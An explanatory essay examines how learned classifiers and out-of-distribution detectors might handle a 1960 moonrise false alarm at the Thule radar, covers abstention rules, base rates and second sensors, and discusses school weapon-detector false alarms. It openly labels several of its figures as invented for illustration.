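The argument below is untested. Nobody appears to have run a learned detector on the 1960 echo, and no recording of it seems to be public. Some of the numbers are invented, including the 0.04-second pulse spacing used earlier and the average missile's speed of 6.5 kilometres per second and climb angle of 25 degrees.

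| Measurement | Moon | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | just above the horizon, in the sector facing Russia | the same |
| Apparent distance | 3,100 km | up to 4,600 km |
| Length of echo | hardly longer than the pulse | hardly longer than the pulse |
| Apparent speed | about 0.2 km/s | about 6.5 km/s |
| Time between fans | 20 minutes | 40 to 70 seconds |

The moon's apparent distance comes from range ambiguity. Its echo takes 2.58 seconds to return, which is 64 pulse intervals of 0.04 seconds plus 0.0206 seconds. A radar that timed the echo from its most recent pulse would place the moon 1,920 miles (about 3,100 kilometres) away. The apparent speed combines the earth's rotation, which carries Thule towards the rising moon at about 0.1 kilometres per second, with the moon's movement across the sky as it would appear at that distance.

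Echo length exposed track D in the earlier example, but it would probably not have exposed the moon. The moon's edges are much farther from the radar than its nearest point, so the CIA's *Moon Bounce Elint* calculates that a rough moon would stretch every radar pulse to about 0.0116 seconds, over a thousand times the length of a typical pulse. But the moon is fairly smooth to radio waves, and most of the reflected energy comes from an area only a few miles across.

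Suppose a classifier of single radar returns receives only the direction, apparent distance and length of each echo, and labels it "missile" or "clutter". Most radar echoes from meteor trails and the aurora come from around 100 kilometres above the ground, and the lower fan reaches that height about 800 kilometres from Thule. If the missiles in the training data appear beyond 1,500 kilometres, distance separates the two classes almost perfectly. Training would probably place the boundary near 1,150 kilometres, so the classifier would label the moon, at an apparent distance of 3,100 kilometres, a "missile".

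This result depends little on the invented pulse spacing. With pulses about 0.04 seconds apart, the moon could appear at any distance up to 6,000 kilometres, and about four-fifths of that range lies on the missile side of the boundary.

The classifier would also repeat the error with every pulse. If a later program counted each "missile" label as separate evidence, it could report a mass attack because of a single mistake about the moon.

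Many radars can also use the change in an echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is moving towards or away from them. Adding this measurement would make the label "clutter" more likely, since the moon approaches Thule at only about 0.1 kilometres per second. It would not guarantee that label, because a missile flying across the beam also has a low speed towards the radar.

**A classifier of tracks.** This classifier combines returns over time, so it can use an object's full speed and direction of climb. The earlier three-label rule can serve as an example. At Thule's latitude the moon's path makes an angle of at most about 13 degrees with the horizon. With a speed of 0.24 kilometres per second, the scores are

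- missile: 0.24 + 0.2 × 13 − 4 ≈ −1.2
- satellite: 2 × 0.24 − 0.2 × 13 − 9 ≈ −11.1
- clutter: 5 − 0.24 ≈ 4.8

The rule labels the moon "clutter" with a confidence of 0.997. The label is correct only because the clutter in the examples also happened to move slowly.

The 20-minute gap does not affect this result, and a learned rule might well not use it. A missile takes 40 to 70 seconds to pass between the fans, depending on its distance, and a satellite 400 kilometres up and heading straight for the radar takes about 40 seconds. The gap therefore hardly helps to tell missiles from satellites, so training would give it weight only if it helped to identify clutter.

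The gap might not reach the classifier, because tracking software usually drops an object it has not detected for a while and could treat two reports 20 minutes apart as separate objects. The sources also disagree about whether there was a gap. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a report from the lower fan followed by one from the upper fan. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Defense Department, describe echoes in only one fan. If that is correct, a track classifier would have received only half a track.

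**Either classifier with an OOD score.** For single returns, a score based on direction, apparent distance and length would accept the moon as a missile, because all three would look normal. A score that included echo strength might catch the error. The moon's effective area is about 7 per cent of the area of its disc, and its echo would be roughly 3,000 times as strong as that of a missile with an effective area of one square metre at 3,100 kilometres. The same missile returns nearly 90 times as much energy from 1,500 kilometres as from 4,600, but a factor of 3,000 is still unusual. A receiver that saturates would hide some of the difference.

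For tracks, the time an object takes to pass between the fans could make a flag almost certain, but only if the score uses that time as a feature. If missiles in the training data take 55 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15, the moon's 1,200 seconds is about 76 standard deviations above the average. The score also compares the moon with every class, including clutter. If the recordings contain patches of aurora that drift between the fans over many minutes, the moon may look like ordinary clutter, in which case the detector would label it correctly without flagging it.

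A detector trained on clutter alone reports anything that does not resemble recorded clutter as a target. If the recordings contain no moonrises, it would probably report the moon, and extra measurements could make the result worse. For example, an echo 3,000 times stronger than usual would help an out-of-distribution score flag the moon as unknown, but it would only make the moon a clearer target for this detector. Adding recordings of a few moonrises to the clutter should solve the problem for the moon.

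### Checking the result against physics

An object that rises above the atmosphere with its engines off moves under gravity alone. A program can use this fact to test whether two radar reports could come from the same missile:

1. Take the object's position and velocity from the lower fan.
2. Calculate its path under gravity, including when and where it should cross the upper fan.
3. Compare this prediction with what the radar measures there. The mismatch is the sum of (measured − predicted)² ÷ σ² over all the measurements, where σ is the normal error of each one.
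4. If the mismatch is too large, report that the object is not behaving like a missile in free flight.

An object 3,100 kilometres away in the lower fan is about 940 kilometres above the ground. To reach the upper fan 20 minutes later, it would have to climb 190 kilometres, at an average of 0.16 kilometres per second. But an unpowered object that started upwards at that speed, with only 0.2 kilometres per second of sideways motion, would hit the ground in less than nine minutes. So the second report did not come from an unpowered object at the apparent distance.

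This sum resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but it compares the measurements with a prediction instead of with the training data. Missiles and satellites both move under gravity, so the mismatch is close to zero for both and does not help a classifier separate them. Training therefore does little to make a network learn the mismatch, just as it did nothing to make the network learn the duration of an echo in the earlier example. A familiarity score can then accept an object whose speed and angle each look normal but whose movements are impossible. The physical check would still catch that object, and it also works for speeds and directions that nobody has recorded, because gravity applies to those too.

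A warning centre that needs 15 minutes' notice cannot wait 20 minutes for a second report, but it does not need to, because a missile should reach the upper fan within about 70 seconds. If the upper fan detects 95 per cent of missiles, the odds that the object is a missile and not the moon fall by a factor of 20 after two minutes without a second report. A broken upper beam would also explain the missing report, so the program would have to confirm that the beam was working.

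Range ambiguity allows an even faster check, which works on single returns. If the radar changes the spacing between pulses from 0.040 to 0.041 seconds, a missile 1,920 miles away still appears at 1,920 miles. The moon's echo now arrives 0.0386 seconds after the latest pulse, so its apparent distance jumps to about 3,590 miles. The "Moon Gater" that engineers later installed also relied on the long delay of the moon's echo, but McManus recalls that shifting the frequency left the receivers slightly out of tune, which routinely turned warning lights yellow in the monitoring room.

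In 1960 the calculation of impact points may have worked as an accidental check of this kind. Ray and Wainstein and colleagues agree that the computer predicted no impacts, though neither account explains why. The computer may not have received a second report in time, or the reports may not have fitted any missile's path. Either way, the program could end without an answer. Replacing it with a network trained to predict impact points would remove this check, because the network would return coordinates for the moon as well as for a missile.

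Physical checks are of little use unless the rules for raising an alarm take account of them. The alarm at Thule went off even though no impact predictions followed. These checks also cannot distinguish a harmless falling object from a warhead, because both follow much the same physical laws. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how, on 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a missile launched from a submarine. A weapon that glides or steers would fail the check, so a program should not treat every object that fails as harmless.

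The check is also hand-written, so whoever writes it can leave something out. Borning mentions the Gemini V spacecraft, which landed 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. A second kind of sensor can catch some of these errors. NORAD's procedures in the 1980s required an independent system to confirm an attack, and an infrared satellite that detects engine flames would detect none on the moon.

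### When each outcome is likely

A detector is most likely to label a moonrise an attack, without flagging it as unfamiliar, if it classifies single returns, its training data contain no moonrises, and it separates missiles from clutter mainly by apparent distance. An OOD score that uses the same few measurements would make little difference. In any design, a low alarm threshold makes a false alarm more likely, as does treating every "target" reported by a detector trained on clutter as a missile.

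If the detector measures speed over time, it will more likely label the moon harmless, since almost all the slow objects in its training data would be clutter. Adding recorded moonrises to that data would make the label more reliable. But the same detector could also label a slow or strangely moving weapon harmless with equal confidence.

A detector can flag an object as unknown only if some measurement of the object is extreme compared with every familiar class and a score or physical check uses that measurement. For the moon, the best candidates are the time it takes to move between the radar fans, the strength of its echo, and the jump in its apparent distance when the pulse spacing changes. The threshold must also be loose enough to trigger the flag, which at a busy radar means more false flags on ordinary echoes.

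## What an "unknown" flag is worth to a warning centre

An "unknown" flag helps a warning centre only if staff can tell that the flagged object is new and have time to find out what it is. New kinds of object are so rare that nearly every flag will be on a familiar kind. Even a correct flag does not show whether the object is dangerous.

### Wrong flags and real novelties

Suppose a radar records 1,000 tracks a day and a new kind of object appears once every five years. (These numbers are invented.) A detector that accepts 95 per cent of familiar tracks wrongly flags 50 of them a day as unknown. Over five years, that makes about 91,000 wrong flags for each new kind of object that appears.

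The detector might also miss that object. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, unfamiliar inputs scored on average three standard deviations higher than familiar ones, and a detector with this threshold caught 91 per cent of them. Since it flags only 5 per cent of familiar tracks, a flag multiplies the odds that a track is new by 0.91 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 18. This raises the odds from about one in 1.8 million to only about one in 100,000.

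A stricter threshold gives fewer wrong flags but misses more new objects:

| Familiar tracks accepted | Wrong flags | New objects missed | Wrong flags per new object caught | Average time between catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 a day | 9% | 100,000 | 5.5 years |
| 99% | 10 a day | 25% | 24,000 | 6.7 years |
| 99.9% | 1 a day | 54% | 3,900 | 11 years |
| 99.99% | 1 every 10 days | 76% | 770 | 21 years |
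| 99.999% | 1 every 100 days | 90% | 180 | 49 years |

At the strictest threshold, staff would see only three or four flags a year, but most staff would go their whole careers without seeing one that marked something new.

Even this table is too optimistic for new objects that resemble familiar ones. On the hardest image benchmark described earlier, one of the strongest detectors missed 65 per cent of new objects while accepting 95 per cent of familiar ones. If the scores for each group followed a bell curve, that miss rate would put the two curves only about 1.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that accepted 99.99 per cent of familiar tracks would then miss more than 99 per cent of new objects.

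Staff could cut the workload by looking only at flags on tracks that the classifier labels "missile". If it wrongly gives that label to two familiar tracks a day, and the detector flags 5 per cent of those (the loosest threshold in the table), staff would see one wrong flag every ten days. The true number would probably be higher, because familiar tracks that the classifier gets wrong are often odd. A serious drawback is that staff would miss the flag on a new weapon if the classifier labelled it "satellite".

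Checking a hundred thousand wrong flags at ten minutes each would take about ten years of one person's working time. A government might reasonably spend that time to catch one object that could otherwise set off a nuclear alarm. But this assumes staff check the last flag as carefully as the first. In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports from weapon detectors in schools risk "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alarms seriously.

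TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that stopped using its detector, which used changes in Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. The detector often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, but the superintendent said the system came nowhere near it. Even 95 per cent accuracy, if it means a wrong alert for one student in twenty, would have given a school of 1,000 students about 50 wrong alerts every morning.

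### When a classifier should abstain

The rule for declining to answer in the previous section is Chow's rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of labels and lets c, the cost of abstaining relative to a wrong label, vary with the input:

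abstain if max_k p_k(x) ≤ 1 − c(x); otherwise give the most probable label.

A varying penalty for abstaining suits a warning centre, because abstaining does little harm if staff have half an hour to investigate and a lot if they have two minutes. The detector abstains less as the penalty, c, rises. With two labels, it never abstains once c is above 0.5, because the more probable label always has a probability of at least 0.5.

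*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-label case with c = 0.2. If the labels are "missile" and "clutter", the detector outputs "missile" when the probability of a missile is above 0.8, "clutter" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The decision depends only on which of the three ranges the probability falls in, so 0.88 and 0.96 produce the same output.

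Missing an attack and raising a false alarm do not cost the same, however. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the more general principle, which is to abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. With invented costs of 100 for a missed missile, 20 for a false alarm and 1 for abstaining, and with p as the probability of a missile, the expected costs are

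- answering "missile": 20 × (1 − p)
- answering "clutter": 100 × p
- abstaining: 1

The detector should therefore answer "missile" only if p is above 0.95 and "clutter" only if p is below 0.01. It abstains between those values, and does so much more readily when "clutter" is the more likely answer.

All of this depends on p being correct. Even on familiar inputs, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. On unfamiliar inputs the rule can fail completely. Track D, the invented object with an unusually long echo, received a confidence of 0.9995 for "missile". Chow's rule would accept that label even if an error were a thousand times as bad as abstaining. Lowering the penalty for abstaining further could raise the threshold enough to flag track D as unknown, but this would also flag a great many ordinary missiles, including track A if the threshold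 rose above its confidence of 0.9997.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the rule can fail in both directions once unfamiliar inputs occur. It constructs one case in which Chow's rule rejects every input although the best rule would accept them all, and another in which Chow's rule accepts every input although the best rule would reject them all. It then corrects the rule by adding a second term. The detector abstains if

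(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p_max) + c_out ÷ r > c_in.

Here p_max is the classifier's confidence, c_in is the loss from rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the loss from accepting an unfamiliar one. The ratio r compares the input's probability under the familiar source with its probability under the unfamiliar source. The left side is the expected loss from giving a label, and the right side is the loss from abstaining.

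Suppose c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.5, and track A, the ordinary missile, is 100 times more probable under the familiar source than under the unfamiliar one. The left side for track A is 0.4 × 0.0003 + 0.5 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.005, which is below 0.1, so the detector labels it. Suppose track D is ten times more probable under the unfamiliar source, so r = 0.1. The left side for track D is about 5, so the detector abstains, although it is almost as confident in its label for track D as in its label for track A.

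The corrected rule solves the problem in theory, but nobody can calculate r for an unrecorded source, so in practice an OOD score has to substitute for r.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: an input may be too noisy to label accurately, or it may come from outside the training distribution. Staff should know which reason applies. A few more seconds of radar data may settle whether a noisy track is a missile or a satellite. If an object matches no label, more radar data may not help, in which case a different sensor is more useful. A single score cannot show which reason applies, which is one reason to score unfamiliar inputs and probable errors separately, as Li and colleagues do in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They also show that improving detection of one can worsen detection of the other. Changing how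 they trained an image classifier made it better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but made its confidence a worse guide to its own mistakes.

### Attack, harmless, or a question

After the detector flags an object as unknown, staff or software still have to decide how to treat it. If they treat every unknown as an attack, a new weapon will trigger a warning, but so will a harmless object such as the moon. They would also have to respond to every wrong flag, and no centre could do that 50 times a day.

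If a warning centre treats every unknown as harmless, it avoids false alarms from the moon but also dismisses new weapons. A country developing a secret missile would benefit from this rule without knowing about it, because the defender would have no recordings of the missile to train on.

The sensible choice is to have people and other sensors investigate an unknown, but that takes time. Wright puts the flight time of a ballistic missile at about 30 minutes and estimates that a president might have 10 of those minutes to decide whether to launch. If nobody has identified the object by then, the people in charge must act as if it were either an attack or harmless. Designers and commanders therefore need to decide in advance what happens when time runs out. An enemy could also launch strange but harmless objects to keep the staff busy investigating them.

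The right default depends on the situation. Suppose new natural objects appear once in five years, and an attack with an unfamiliar weapon is expected once in 1,000 years. A correct flag is 200 times more likely to mark a natural object than an attack. If a severe crisis raises the chance of such an attack to one in 1,000 for a single week, the chance of a new natural object that week is still about one in 260, so the odds that the object is natural fall to about 4 to 1.

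Wright worries that international tension could change how staff interpret ambiguous warning data, and these numbers lend that worry some support. Staff would be right to take an unknown more seriously in a crisis. But harmless events such as moonrise would still occur as usual, and staff would then have good reason to suspect an attack.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor is most useful if it is fooled by different things than the first. For example, the moon can fool a radar but not an infrared satellite, and sunlight on clouds can fool the satellite but not the radar.

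As an illustration, suppose a radar and an infrared satellite each give a false warning on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give a false warning on the same day with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or about once in 2,700 years. But suppose that 1 per cent of the radar's false warnings have a cause that also affects the satellite. The probability becomes

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

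which is about once in 250 years. Engineers could eliminate all of the satellite's other false warnings and hardly improve this figure, because the shared causes account for most of it.

Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each independently detects 95 per cent of attacks, both will detect only about 90 per cent. That share may be much lower for a new weapon whose engine burns unusually briefly or faintly. A warning centre can avoid some of these misses by weighing the second sensor's result as evidence without requiring it to confirm the attack.

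Two sensors that rely on different physics can still make errors with the same cause. If one computer relays the results of both, a fault like the failed chip of 1980 can corrupt them together. If engineers train a radar detector and an infrared detector on the same simulations, both will lack examples of whatever the simulations left out. Sensors may also agree because the event is real. A second sensor would have confirmed the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 without revealing its purpose.

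In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises this kind of calculation more broadly. Leveson argues that engineers can combine the reliabilities of separate parts only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way together as they do alone, and do not affect one another through feedback. Modern warning and command systems generally do not meet these conditions. Software also does not fail at random, so a failure probability for it may mean very little.

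One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced brief false signals when they extended during descent, which was normal. The software treated such a signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software each worked as designed.

A human reviewer who looks at the same image that misled the detector is not an independent sensor either. At a school in Maryland, several people correctly rejected a false alarm, but armed police still came.

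### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, eating Doritos after football practice. The county's schools used Omnilert, software that searches surveillance video for guns, and it flagged Allen as possibly holding one. The four students filed a lawsuit in November 2026. According to International Business Times' summary of the suit, *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026), the students say the software assigned the detection a confidence of 90 per cent.

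Two groups of people then reviewed the alert. Omnilert's own monitoring staff passed it on. School and police officials looked at it next and cancelled it within two minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
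- 7:17: The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts what happened next according to the students' complaint. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the students. The officers, who had not seen the cancellation, handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon.

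The principal reported the alert without noticing that officials had already cancelled it, according to an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education described in The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal saw the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

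The school system's procedure already assigned the decision to trained safety staff. Other administrators, including principals, received alerts and cancellations only for awareness. But the alert sent for awareness was enough to start a police response, and by the time the officers set out, an uncertain image had been reported as a person with a weapon. In a warning centre, people could similarly drop the words "unknown, under investigation" as they passed a message on.

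An "unknown" flag might have made Omnilert's reviewers more careful. It would have done little about the later failure, because the officials who reviewed the alert judged it correctly without one, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who had the alert.

It is also unclear whether the image was OOD. Crisp packets are common, but no public account establishes what was in the software's training data. According to the inspector general, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an unidentified object extending slightly from it, and not just to the packet. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object's reflectiveness contributed. The image may therefore have resembled familiar pictures of guns too closely to be flagged by an OOD score.

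The county's figures illustrate the base-rate problem. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required police notification. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 initial detections required police notification.

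According to the lawsuit, more than 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, the figures show that somebody who received an alert should have expected it to be harmless, whatever its confidence score. They do not establish that the software's 90 per cent confidence was badly calibrated, since other alerts may have had much lower confidence.

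The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same information, and training staff twice a year. The students' lawyers go further in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, recommending that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers and that the designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Both measures would also make sense in a missile-warning centre. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, and no court has ruled on the students' claims.

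### Other school alarms

Human review failed more plainly in Florida in December 2025. A detector made by ZeroEyes flagged a student in a military costume who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. The company says trained employees, many with military or police experience, review alerts before sending them. This alert still went out, the school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms until he found the student in the band room.

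The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told The Washington Post that this was not an error, because sending police was better than not sending them. He said school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". That may be a reasonable policy for a school, where an unnecessary police visit usually does less harm than a shooting. It is much less reasonable for a nuclear alarm, where the response to a false warning could be as destructive as a real attack.

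Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that the same policy can affect reviewers. If a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter, he says, the person checking the image will lean towards calling it a weapon. If he is right, human review removes fewer false alarms in the most urgent cases, where it matters most.

School detectors miss real guns too. In January 2025 a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School, a Nashville school that used Omnilert. The Post, citing CNN, reports that the shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. An "unknown" flag would not have helped if the gun was too small or indistinct in the images for the software to pick it out at all.

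These cases came to public attention because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such detectors fail. ZeroEyes says its product has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Maryland has begun a broader evaluation of weapon detection across its 24 local school systems, but the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) notes that the information collected is not a public record. Outsiders may therefore have to rely on summaries.

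### Should nuclear warning use learned detectors?

Leveson argues that the most critical nuclear systems should use only rigorous development practices, which rules out "unassurable technologies like AI". She would also minimise ordinary software wherever engineers can use hardware whose behaviour is easier to guarantee. She thinks the false alarms of the past 50 years caused no disaster mostly because engineers designed these systems very conservatively.

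She argues that engineers need grounds for trusting a system before they use it, and she does not expect new methods of analysis to provide those grounds for AI in the foreseeable future. The OOD results support her on one important point, because miss rates vary so much with the choice of unfamiliar objects that a good result on one set gives little assurance about another.

The moonrise alarm complicates her argument, because people wrote every rule at Thule and the system still failed on an object they had not considered. Keeping learned detectors out would not remove that kind of error, but it would make the error easier to understand. The engineers at Thule could identify the moon's echoes as the cause and add a rule for them, whereas retraining a network on moonrises might change how it classifies other objects.

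Learned detectors could reduce false alarms, which is the purpose of Northrop Grumman's program for infrared warning satellites. Staff would then have more time to examine unusual tracks, provided that the program did not also discard real launches.

A compromise would be to allow a learned detector that had passed OOD tests. Such tests are better than none, but they cannot easily provide the assurance that Leveson wants. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of new kinds of object, testers would need to try 59 kinds and find that it flagged every one, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. At one new natural object every five years, collecting them would take nearly 300 years. Testers would have to hold out known objects or invent new ones instead, and the result would depend on how well their choices represented the objects that the detector would meet in use.

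Trial operation has a similar limit. Suppose a government wants to be 95 per cent confident that a detector raises a false attack warning less than once in ten years. If false warnings occur at random, the detector would have to run for about 30 years without one. After any major retraining, the 30 years would have to start again.

Designers could also let a learned detector advise staff without giving it the power to raise or cancel an alarm. This would be safer than putting it in control, because a hand-written system would still report an attack that the detector missed. But the principal's copy of the Omnilert alert was also advisory. An advisory flag can influence a decision as much as an official one if people do not know its status or have time to check it.

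Wright proposes changing the weapons policy instead of the detector. He argues that the United States should stop keeping its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, since its submarines could still retaliate after an attack. US policy has treated the ability to launch on warning as an important part of deterrence, and giving it up would mean accepting that an attack might destroy those missiles on the ground. But staff would have much longer to investigate an unknown. An hour would be enough to tell a missile from the rising moon, because any ballistic missile would have landed by then.
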